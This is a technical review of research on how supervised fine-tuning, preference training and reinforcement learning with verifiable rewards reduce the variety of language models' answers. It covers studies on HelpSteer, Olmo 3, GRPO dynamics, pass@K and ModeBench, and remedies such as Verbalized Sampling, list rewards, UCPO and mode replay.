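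Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

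In four other preference data sets, which didn't control for correctness, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these data sets, so human psychology can't directly explain them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models write more predictably but hardly increased their preference for predictable text when they judged writing.

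The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but not that they are biased. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and base models may assign higher probability to clear, well-organized text. If so, some of the measured α belongs in r_true.

The estimate is also too small to explain a severe collapse in long answers. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, so the equivalent α for a 100-token answer is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which is roughly like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. If the same estimate held for one-word answers, γ would be 6.7 and the collapse would be severe, but HelpSteer's answers are typically much longer.

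### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks a model for several answers, each with a probability, and then draws one. For example, the request could be for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. A user who wants less common jokes can ask only for those with a probability below 0.10.

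The reasoning is that a model that has lost variety still gives its most likely response to any request. If asked for one joke, the model gives its default joke, but if asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a distribution, which may resemble the one it learned in pretraining. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, gpt-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not sample from it, which fits this explanation.

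On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests, measured by the distance between embeddings. But much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, with or without probabilities. Human raters scored how different pairs of answers were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
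|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The probabilities helped with poems and stories but made little difference to jokes. They also added little on questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". A hundred answers covered 10% of the correct ones when the researchers asked for one at a time, 64% when they asked for plain lists, and 67% to 71% when they used the three versions of Verbalized Sampling.

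Liu and colleagues tested similar questions and found no consistent benefit from adding a request for probabilities to a prompt that asks for every answer. Within the first 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones without probabilities and 87.2% with them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them.

Probabilities are more useful for reproducing how often answers occur in text. Zhang and colleagues compared how often models named each US state with how often the state's name appeared in a large web corpus. The divergence from the corpus was 0.44 for plain lists and 0.12 to 0.13 for Verbalized Sampling. But the plain lists gave every state equally often, so they were better for getting an even spread.

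Verbalized Sampling can also lower quality. A judging model scored GPT-4.1's stories 59.7 out of 100 with ordinary requests and 54.5 with the basic version of the method, though asking for a plain list of stories gave almost the same score, 54.9. Accuracy on factual questions didn't fall. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones, but all the models in these tests are now old.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, that its developers saved after each stage of post-training. On poems, the base model's variety score was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed near 30% throughout, and after DPO it was 67% of the base model's score.

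SFT removed more than half of the base model's variety before the model had seen any preference data, and DPO removed another 22%. Typicality bias, raters' preference for typical answers, could explain some of the loss from DPO, but the loss from SFT must have another cause.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked at the stages in more detail. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model after each stage along with its training data. All 13 come from the same base model, through three lines of training:

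- The Think line learns to reason before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, and DPO and RLVR follow.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT, then goes through SFT again on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- The RL-Zero line applies RLVR to the base model without SFT or DPO. It has six versions, mostly trained on different kinds of task.

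The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, maths, instructions, stories and contested questions. They measured variety in four ways: the range of wording, the distance between embeddings, how often answers contradicted one another, and an effective number of different answers computed from the embeddings. They removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

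The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during SFT, while the Instruct line lost much more than the Think line during DPO. This may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages, since DPO can remove little variety from a model that SFT has already narrowed.

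The Instruct line begins with the narrowed Think model, so its 38% loss reflects a partial recovery. The second round of SFT, on broader data, restored about 40% of the variety that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on one or two teachers. That advice is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two sets of examples also differ in their tasks and in whether they include reasoning.

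The answers became less varied in content, with the effective number of different answers falling from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the range of wording stayed level or rose. Think lost the most variety, 78% and 79%, on two tasks where a range of views or claims matters. Stories from both the Think and Instruct lines lost 63% of their variety by the same measure, but a judging model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

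RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive given its lower accuracy. Its versions correctly answered 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Skipping SFT and DPO preserved variety but also left the model much closer to the base model.

The researchers then tested whether written reasoning narrows the answers. They made the Think models skip it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the school maths problems and by 32 points on a set of geometry problems, but variety hardly changed. The main exceptions were stories, where removing the reasoning recovered about a seventh of the lost variety, and a test of following instructions, where it recovered about a sixth. The developers had trained these models to reason first, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained to answer directly would do.

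### Removing wrong answers or narrowing correct ones

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. A base model that gives eight different wrong answers to a problem has more varied outputs than a model that always answers correctly. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the fall in variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. The share of the fall that remains among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

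Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the fall in variety on the instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The claim that post-training merely filters out errors is therefore close to right for some code but mostly wrong for following instructions.

Variety among correct answers is useful when a user asks a model many times and takes the most common answer. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. These models differ in many other ways, but the same pattern appeared across the maths tasks.

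### What a different prompt can recover

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore variety on their own, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because it tested only one such change, removing the reasoning. They sent the same prompts to every model and didn't ask for lists, use Verbalized Sampling or reorder the prompts.

Hou and Tang did reorder prompts, which made the answers to their abstract puzzles much more varied in all six models they tested. One of the six was OLMo-3.1-32B, a larger relative of the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested. Both findings can be true because training determines how a model's answers to a given prompt are distributed, and reordering the prompt changes that distribution. The studies also measured variety differently. Karouzos and colleagues used the distance between embeddings, while Hou and Tang counted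 distinct correct solutions.

The evidence suggests that prompting recovers only part of the variety lost in open-ended writing. Verbalized Sampling brought Tulu 3's poems from 24% to 67% of the base model's variety. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap between assistants and base models without closing it. For puzzles, Hou and Tang measured how much variety a user can gain by reordering a prompt, but they tested only post-trained models, so the size of the original loss and the share that reordering recovers are unknown.

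## Why rewarding any correct answer leads to one answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check whether a model's own answers are correct, so the model isn't copying the habits of its examples, as in supervised fine-tuning, or of its judges, as in preference training. A model could keep all its correct answers through RLVR, but in several experiments it has ended up with one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives two reasons. The reward is the same whether a model repeats one correct answer or varies its answers, and the sampling used in training favours whichever correct answer is already more likely.

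### The same score for one answer or five

RLVR raises a model's expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward on a problem x is the total probability of the correct answers:

J = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in Y*

In the subset-sum puzzle, J = 1 for a model that always gives {22, 40}, for one that gives each of the five subsets a fifth of the time, and for any mixture in between. Lochab and colleagues prove that every model that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum, so the objective does not favor one spread of correct answers over another.

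This shows only that training permits collapse. Something in the training process must also push the model towards one answer.

### How the likelier answer pulls ahead

A common RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight or 16, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

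Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

Lochab and colleagues simplify the model to a list of whole answers, each with a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that a problem has two correct answers, A with probability 0.30 and B with 0.20, and one wrong answer, C, with 0.50. Training then favours A in four steps:

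1. A appears more often. A group of eight contains 2.4 copies of A and 1.6 copies of B on average.
2. A gets a larger update. Every correct copy has the same advantage and raises its answer's score by the same amount, so A's score rises 1.5 times as much as B's.
3. The ratio of A to B grows, which makes A even more common in the next group.
4. An answer that has become rare drops out of the groups. An answer with a probability of 2% appears in a group of eight only 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸), and no update raises its score when it is absent.

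The average effect is easy to calculate if training follows the slope of J directly. A step of size η changes the score of a correct answer with probability p by η × p × (1 − J), and that of a wrong answer by −η × p × J. The log of the ratio between A and B therefore changes by

η × (1 − J) × (p_A − p_B)

This is positive whenever A is more likely than B and the model still makes mistakes. With η = 1, one step looks like this:

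| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Change in score | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability × e to the power of the change | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.389 |
| Probability after dividing by the total, 0.959 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The model's accuracy rises from 50% to 59%. Both correct answers become more likely, but A goes from 1.5 to 1.58 times as likely as B. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this shift toward A.

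### Collapse happens while errors remain

The factor (1 − J) makes the drift fade as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Continuing the same calculation, with no random sampling, gives these results:

| Accuracy (J) | A's share of the correct answers | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 69% | About 9 |
| 99% | 83% | About 65 |
| 99.9% | 93% | More than 500 |

Variety falls as accuracy rises, and the last small gains in accuracy reduce variety the most and take the most steps. A run that ended at 90% accuracy would leave B with nearly a third of the correct answers. If a model never made a mistake on a problem before RLVR began, training on that problem would make none of its answers more or less likely.

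GRPO's version of the drift also fades, though less smoothly. In a group of eight answers with one mistake, dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage of each correct answer from 0.125 to 0.38. But a model that is right 99% of the time produces a group with no mistakes 92% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

The size of the initial gap also matters. If A and B start at 0.26 and 0.24 instead, A's share of the correct answers rises only from 52% to 59% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. This average drift is too slow to explain a collapse, so chance must widen the gap first. One group might contain four copies of A and one of B, and the next group would then start from a larger gap. Lochab and colleagues prove that unequal counts must occur, but their proof assumes a model that gives only correct answers. GRPO would not update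 such a model, so a gap that arises by chance can grow only while the model still makes mistakes.

They also call the last step of the process irreversible, which is too strong because a softmax never lowers a probability to zero. A missing answer also doesn't always lose probability. In the worked update, a very rare correct answer would keep almost the same score, but its probability would rise by about 4% because the total fell to 0.959. A's probability rose by 21%, so the rare answer would still become less likely relative to A. Its own probability would start to fall later, when wrong answers have less probability left to redistribute. Recovery may be very hard in practice, since an answer with a probability of 0.01% would appear about once in 1,250 groups of eight.

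### Do all correct answers grow at the same rate?

Theorists disagree about whether the average update favours the likelier answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with the calculation above. It argues that the feedback loop operates even with perfect exploration and no noise, and that collapse is inevitable if training maximises expected reward.

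Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. In their model, the relative growth of an answer's probability depends only on how its reward compares with the average. A and B have the same reward, so they grow at the same rate. When accuracy reaches 59%, A would have probability 0.356 and B 0.238, and A would still be exactly 1.5 times as likely as B. Variety would disappear only through chance, because small groups over-represent some answers and nothing restores the original ratio. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar do predict a steady winner-takes-all effect for STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers.

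The two models differ in how much one copy of an answer counts. With the list of scores, every copy adds the same amount to its answer's score, so common answers gain more. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, a copy of a rare answer raises its probability by a larger proportion, which exactly offsets its rarity. In both models, a long enough run with small groups can end with one dominant answer. In the first, the initial favourite usually wins, while in the second, each answer's chance of winning equals its initial share.

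Real language models follow neither rule exactly, because all their answers depend on the same network weights, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect on correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for a set of maths problems. They had another language model sort the solutions by method. Reinforcing one solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, and to lower or barely change the probability of those that used different methods. This supports treating a method as a unit that competes with other methods, as Lochab and colleagues do, but it doesn't show which growth rule is more accurate.

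### Evidence from a toy model and from ModeBench

Lochab and colleagues tested their four steps on a list of 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran GRPO for 300 training steps, five times from each of three starting points. When the probabilities of the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one became dominant in all five runs. The entropy of the correct outputs fell to 16% of its maximum, so the dominant output had roughly 96% of their combined probability. With a milder ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the output that started as most likely again became dominant in every run. Entropy fell to 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to a share of about 90%.

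When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, one still came to dominate in every run. The same output dominated three runs and the other two dominated one each, so chance seems to be enough to start the process. The experiment uses the same list of scores as the derivation, so it confirms that the derivation's steps follow from its assumptions but doesn't show that language models behave this way.

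ModeBench provides more direct evidence. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained small models on 384 problems from each domain, making eight passes with 16 rollouts per problem in each, then tested them on 128 other problems from the same domain. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared pairwise diversity before and after training with GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and a related method called MaxRL. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and domain, averaged over five runs each.

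The largest effect was in the Python domain. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22. Variety also fell in the other model sizes and at harder levels. On the second level of graph colouring, a model with half a billion parameters had an effective number of 1.04 solutions after Dr. GRPO, meaning it had collapsed almost completely to one solution.

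Pairwise diversity ignores wrong answers, so its drop can't come simply from the models giving fewer of them. But training changes which problems have enough correct answers to measure, so some of the measured drop could come from comparing different problems. The models were also prompted to give only the final answer, whereas most RLVR trains models to reason in writing first. The largest model trained, at 3 billion parameters, was far smaller than the models most people use.

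### Better at one attempt, worse at many

The best-known evidence that RLVR narrows a model comes from maths and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using pass@K, the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. The trained models did better when K was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once K reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions.

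Yue and colleagues also followed a model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. The six training algorithms they tried gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped a little, but the trained model still didn't catch up with the base model. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as unpredictable as the base model's didn't close the gap either.

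Base models could have done well by guessing, since many attempts give many chances to hit the right number. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the result.

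An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@128 falls to 56%.

Lochab and colleagues say that their mechanism explains this trade-off, but the explanation needs another step. In the list model, each update raises J on average, so the success rate on a problem should not fall to 0.1%. The drop must come from training on other problems. A method that works for most of the training set could become so dominant that the model rarely tries the one an unusual problem needs. Huang, Xu and Li's findings about competing methods make this plausible, but the list model leaves out this effect.

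Pass@K is also an indirect measure of variety. A typical maths problem has one correct final answer, and pass@K measures whether any of K attempts reaches it, so a model could get the same score whether it kept three methods for every problem or only one. ModeBench measures the loss of correct alternatives, while Yue and colleagues measured the loss of the ability to solve a problem at all.

### Later replies about the limits of training

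Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them new abilities. Later work disputes this. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to solve mazes. The base model never solved mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The base model was very weak at this task, which probably left more room for new abilities than in maths. Still, the result shows that a base model's success over many attempts is not always an upper limit on what it can do after RLVR.

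Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of maths problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems the model solved in at least seven of its eight rollouts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

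Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256 but can still concentrate the model's answers. However, one success in eight can be luck. If the true success rate is 0.5%, pass@256 is 72%, and more training can still raise it.

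Two further results support the argument. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates can only push down wrong answers, because there are no correct ones to reinforce. This fits the idea that the model loses abilities because training repeatedly rewards familiar successes.

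The effect of longer training is disputed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, expands it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite order, with losses growing in later passes. They reused the same problems 20 times, so a long run with new problems might behave differently.

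Very long training can also make a model less accurate. Huang, Xu and Li trained Qwen and Phi models with five versions of RLVR. Accuracy rose and then dropped sharply with all five, including two that penalized moving away from a reference model. They argue that a model needs several methods to stay accurate across many problems, so concentrating on one eventually causes the drop. As a warning sign, they track how similar the updates from different rollouts are, and this similarity rose before accuracy fell. That fits their account, but a general breakdown in training could also make the rollouts more alike before accuracy drops.

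### Why reinforcement learning left Olmo 3's answers varied

Karouzos and colleagues found much less narrowing in the Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, which kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This seems to contradict ModeBench, but several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

The most likely reason is that RLVR changed these Olmo models very little. The base model solved 56% of a set of school maths problems, about the same as the RLVR-only versions. The list model predicts little narrowing when accuracy barely moves. In the worked example, raising accuracy from 50% to 59% raised A's share of the correct answers from 60% to only 61%.

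RLVR did narrow the Olmo 3 Instruct line on the same maths problems. It removed 37% of the base model's variety, the largest loss at any stage other than supervised fine-tuning, but the average loss across all 15 tasks was small. The list model doesn't predict the slight increase in variety at the Think line's RLVR stage, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to how narrow that model already was.

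The type of reward seems to matter too. The RLVR-only versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests of code narrow the model's answers more than broader rewards do. There were few versions, so the difference could have other causes.

Embedding distance could also miss some of the loss. Two colourings of a graph that differ in one digit have nearly identical embeddings, but ModeBench counts them as separate solutions. A model could therefore lose most of its correct colourings with almost no change in the embedding distance that Karouzos and colleagues measured. Their measure also includes wrong answers.

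The training sets also differed. In ModeBench, each model saw the same 384 problems of one kind eight times, for a total of 128 rollouts per problem. Four of the six RLVR-only Olmo models each trained on about 105,000 prompts. Repeating a small set gives an answer the model already favours more chances to gain probability over the others, and the model may also learn one approach that fits the whole set. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that pass@256 fell between the fifth and twentieth passes, which is consistent with this.

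Model size is a weaker explanation. The ModeBench models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the Olmo models had 7 billion. But ModeBench found the same pattern at all three sizes it tested, and Yue and colleagues found the pass@K trade-off in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may still narrow more slowly. Neither study tested this by training models of very different sizes on the same multi-solution tasks.

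Testing the published Olmo 3 models on ModeBench after each stage of training would help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the RLVR-only models still gave varied correct solutions, the metric could not explain the disagreement, and the amount and kind of training would be the more likely cause.

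## Training models to give several answers

If RLVR narrows a model because every correct answer earns the same reward, a different reward should preserve more of the answers. Several groups have tested versions of this idea. Some aim for completeness by rewarding a model for the number of correct answers in one response. Others aim for variety by keeping one answer per response and changing the training so that repeated responses differ.

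### Rewarding every correct answer in a list

Puri and colleagues prompt a model to reason once and then write exactly K different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers:

R = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*], summed over i = 1 to K

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the subset-sum puzzle with K = 3, a list of {14, 48}, {22, 40} and {16, 45} earns 2. A list that repeats an answer earns 0, so the model can't earn 3 by listing {22, 40} three times.

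The effect of this reward depends on K and on N, the number of correct answers to the problem:

- If N and K are both 1, it is the ordinary RLVR reward.
- If N is 1 and K is larger, the model earns 1 when any of its K guesses is right, so training raises pass@K within a single response.
- If N is larger than K, any K correct answers earn the maximum.
- If K is at least N, only the complete set earns the maximum.

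When N is larger than K, the reward doesn't favor one correct list over another, just as ordinary RLVR doesn't distinguish between single correct answers. The puzzle has ten different lists of three correct subsets, and each earns 3. A model could therefore get the full reward while giving the same three subsets on every request.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets. The first has 25,000 patient descriptions for training, each with a reference list of plausible diagnoses. The second has questions with one right answer that depends on two particular paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often has to guess. The third has short programming tasks. The table compares the trained model with one trained using ordinary single-answer RLVR, which either answered three separate times or was prompted to write a list.

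| | Single-answer training, three separate answers | Single-answer training, prompted list | Trained to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: share of answers correct | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis: accuracy of one chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis: tokens for three answers | 1,191 | 695 | 677 |
| Missing evidence: correct answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Code: correct programs out of three | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
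| Code: accuracy of one chosen answer | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

On diagnosis, prompting the single-answer model for a list accounts for 0.05 of the 0.17 gain, and the new reward for the other 0.12. Almost all of the token savings come from listing, because the model reasons once instead of three times. Listing also seems to explain why the chosen answer, which is the first in the list, is less accurate, since its accuracy is 0.42 with or without the new reward.

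The two accuracy rows for diagnosis can't use the same standard. For separate samples, the researchers chose one of the three answers at random, so the accuracy of the chosen answer should match the share of answers that were correct, but the first is 0.50 and the second is 0.62. A stricter test for the chosen answer, such as matching the patient's main diagnosis, would explain the difference.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Puri and colleagues report a share of 0.68 for lists of three on an evaluation set of 5,000 questions, rather than 0.79. That is barely above the prompted list's 0.67, though the prompted model might also have scored lower on those questions.

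The 0.79 score is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many of the correct answers the model found. In one example, a 61-year-old man has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the reference list has nine conditions. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two of the three are on the list, so the share correct is 0.67, but the model found only two of the nine. Because it gave three answers (K = 3), it could have found at most a third of them. In separate training runs, increasing the number of answers from two to five lowered the share correct from 0.78 to 0.62 but raised the number of correct diagnoses from about 1.6 to 3.1.

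For the questions with missing evidence, the trained model's list contained the right answer 27% of the time, and the prompted list did 23% of the time. The 17% for separate samples seems to be the success rate of a single sample, since it is no higher than the accuracy of one chosen answer (19%), so it can't be compared with the chance that one of three guesses is right.

The gain is largest on code, but the baseline is weak. When the untrained model wrote a list, its first program was right 34% of the time, compared with 29% for the model with single-answer training. The researchers also count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ, which is a loose test. In their example, the trained model writes three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in what they store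 in variables.

### Adding a confidence to each answer

A second version of the reward has the model state a confidence qᵢ between 0 and 1 for each answer, and subtracts the average squared error:

R = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*] − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*])²

The average penalty is smallest when each confidence equals the probability that its answer is right. The output resembles Verbalized Sampling's list of answers with probabilities, except that training rewards accurate probabilities.

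On diagnosis, this version cut the calibration error for whole lists from 0.13 to 0.02 and hardly changed the share of correct answers (0.77). It worked less well on the questions with missing evidence, where the first answer's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The confidences also add up to 1 in the case of the man coughing up blood (0.45, 0.35 and 0.20), even though several diagnoses could count as correct at once.

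A list's calibration score is based on the probability that at least one of its answers is right, so a model could be perfectly calibrated by this measure and still leave out most of the correct answers.

### A penalty for uneven probabilities

Lochab and colleagues keep one answer per response and add a penalty for favouring some correct answers over others. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

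log Z − τ × KL(u‖q)

Z is the total probability of all correct answers, q gives each solution's share of that total, and u gives every solution an equal share. The divergence KL(u‖q) is 0 when the shares are equal and grows without limit as any share approaches zero. In the puzzle, it would be 2.08 if {22, 40} had 96% of Z and the other four subsets had 1% each. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

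They give a practical reason for wanting equal shares. Suppose a change, such as a room no longer being free, later rules out one of five correct answers, and nobody knows in advance which one. A model that gives each of the five equally often will still be right 80% of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer will never be right if that answer is the one ruled out.

Training can't calculate the penalty exactly because it sees only the correct answers in the current group of rollouts. UCPO therefore divides GRPO's total push among the n correct rollouts, giving rollout i the share

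wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/pᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for that answer. Less likely answers get a larger share. Take a group with three copies of A, which has probability 0.30, and two of B, which has probability 0.20. GRPO gives A 60% of the push. The second term alone would give A and B 50% each. With τ = 0.2, A gets 58%.

By the earlier calculation for collapse, this slows the drift towards A but doesn't reverse it, because A still gets a larger share of the push than B. The gap between their shares narrows from 20 points to 16. With τ = 0.2, the exact objective would start to even out the shares once accuracy passed 80%. The practical version doesn't, because it only redistributes GRPO's push, which is zero in any group without mistakes. UCPO therefore stops balancing the answers once the model has learned to solve a problem.

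The gains on maths are moderate. Lochab and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks. Average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was almost unchanged in the two larger models and fell by 2 points in the smallest. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13 points, or four more problems out of 30, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition.

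The researchers also measured variety more directly than pass@64 does, by calculating the share of equations in each correct response that appeared in none of the model's other correct responses. This share rose from 0.18 to 0.22. An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable text, nearly matched UCPO's pass@64 on one of the larger models (83.1% against 83.3%), but its share of distinct equations was no higher than GRPO's. A higher pass@64 is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept more solutions.

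On ModeBench, where a checker counts solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that UCPO changed pairwise diversity by less than 0.01 on average. They used a model with half a billion parameters and didn't tune the method for the task, so UCPO might do better with a larger model or with tuning. But the result fits the calculation above.

### Rehearsing one example of each solution

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a different fix, mode replay. The first time a model finds a correct solution to a training problem, the program stores that answer. Later copies of the same solution are not stored. During the rest of training, the model also practises the stored answers, with this loss:

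L(x) = −(1/|B|) × Σ_c log p(e_c | x) / |e_c|

B is the set of stored solutions to problem x and has at most 16 members. For each solution c, e_c is the stored answer and |e_c| is its length in tokens. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with each solution included once, so a solution the model found 100 times gets the same weight as one it found once.

In the simplified model with a list of scores, replay gives a stored solution a push proportional to 1/k − p, where k is the number of stored solutions and p is the solution's current probability. If all five subsets are stored and {8, 16, 38} has fallen to 1%, its push is proportional to 1/5 − 0.01 = 0.19. Under GRPO, a solution that rare would almost never appear in a group and would get almost no push. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this model, a stored solution's probability can't fall to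 zero. Replay doesn't search for solutions the model has never found.

Re:Dr and Re:Max add replay to two versions of RLVR. Re:Dr uses Dr. GRPO, and Re:Max uses MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are scarce. In a group of 16 answers, MaxRL gives a single correct answer an advantage of 15, but if eight are correct, each gets an advantage of 1. The table shows how much replay added on new test problems, averaged over ModeBench's domains.

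| Model | Re:Dr: pass@8 | Re:Dr: pairwise diversity | Re:Max: pass@8 | Re:Max: pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Replay improved accuracy and variety in all three models, and added only 2.4% to the training time where the researchers measured it. On the second level of graph colouring, it raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 with Dr. GRPO to 1.55, but most problems still had one strongly favoured answer.

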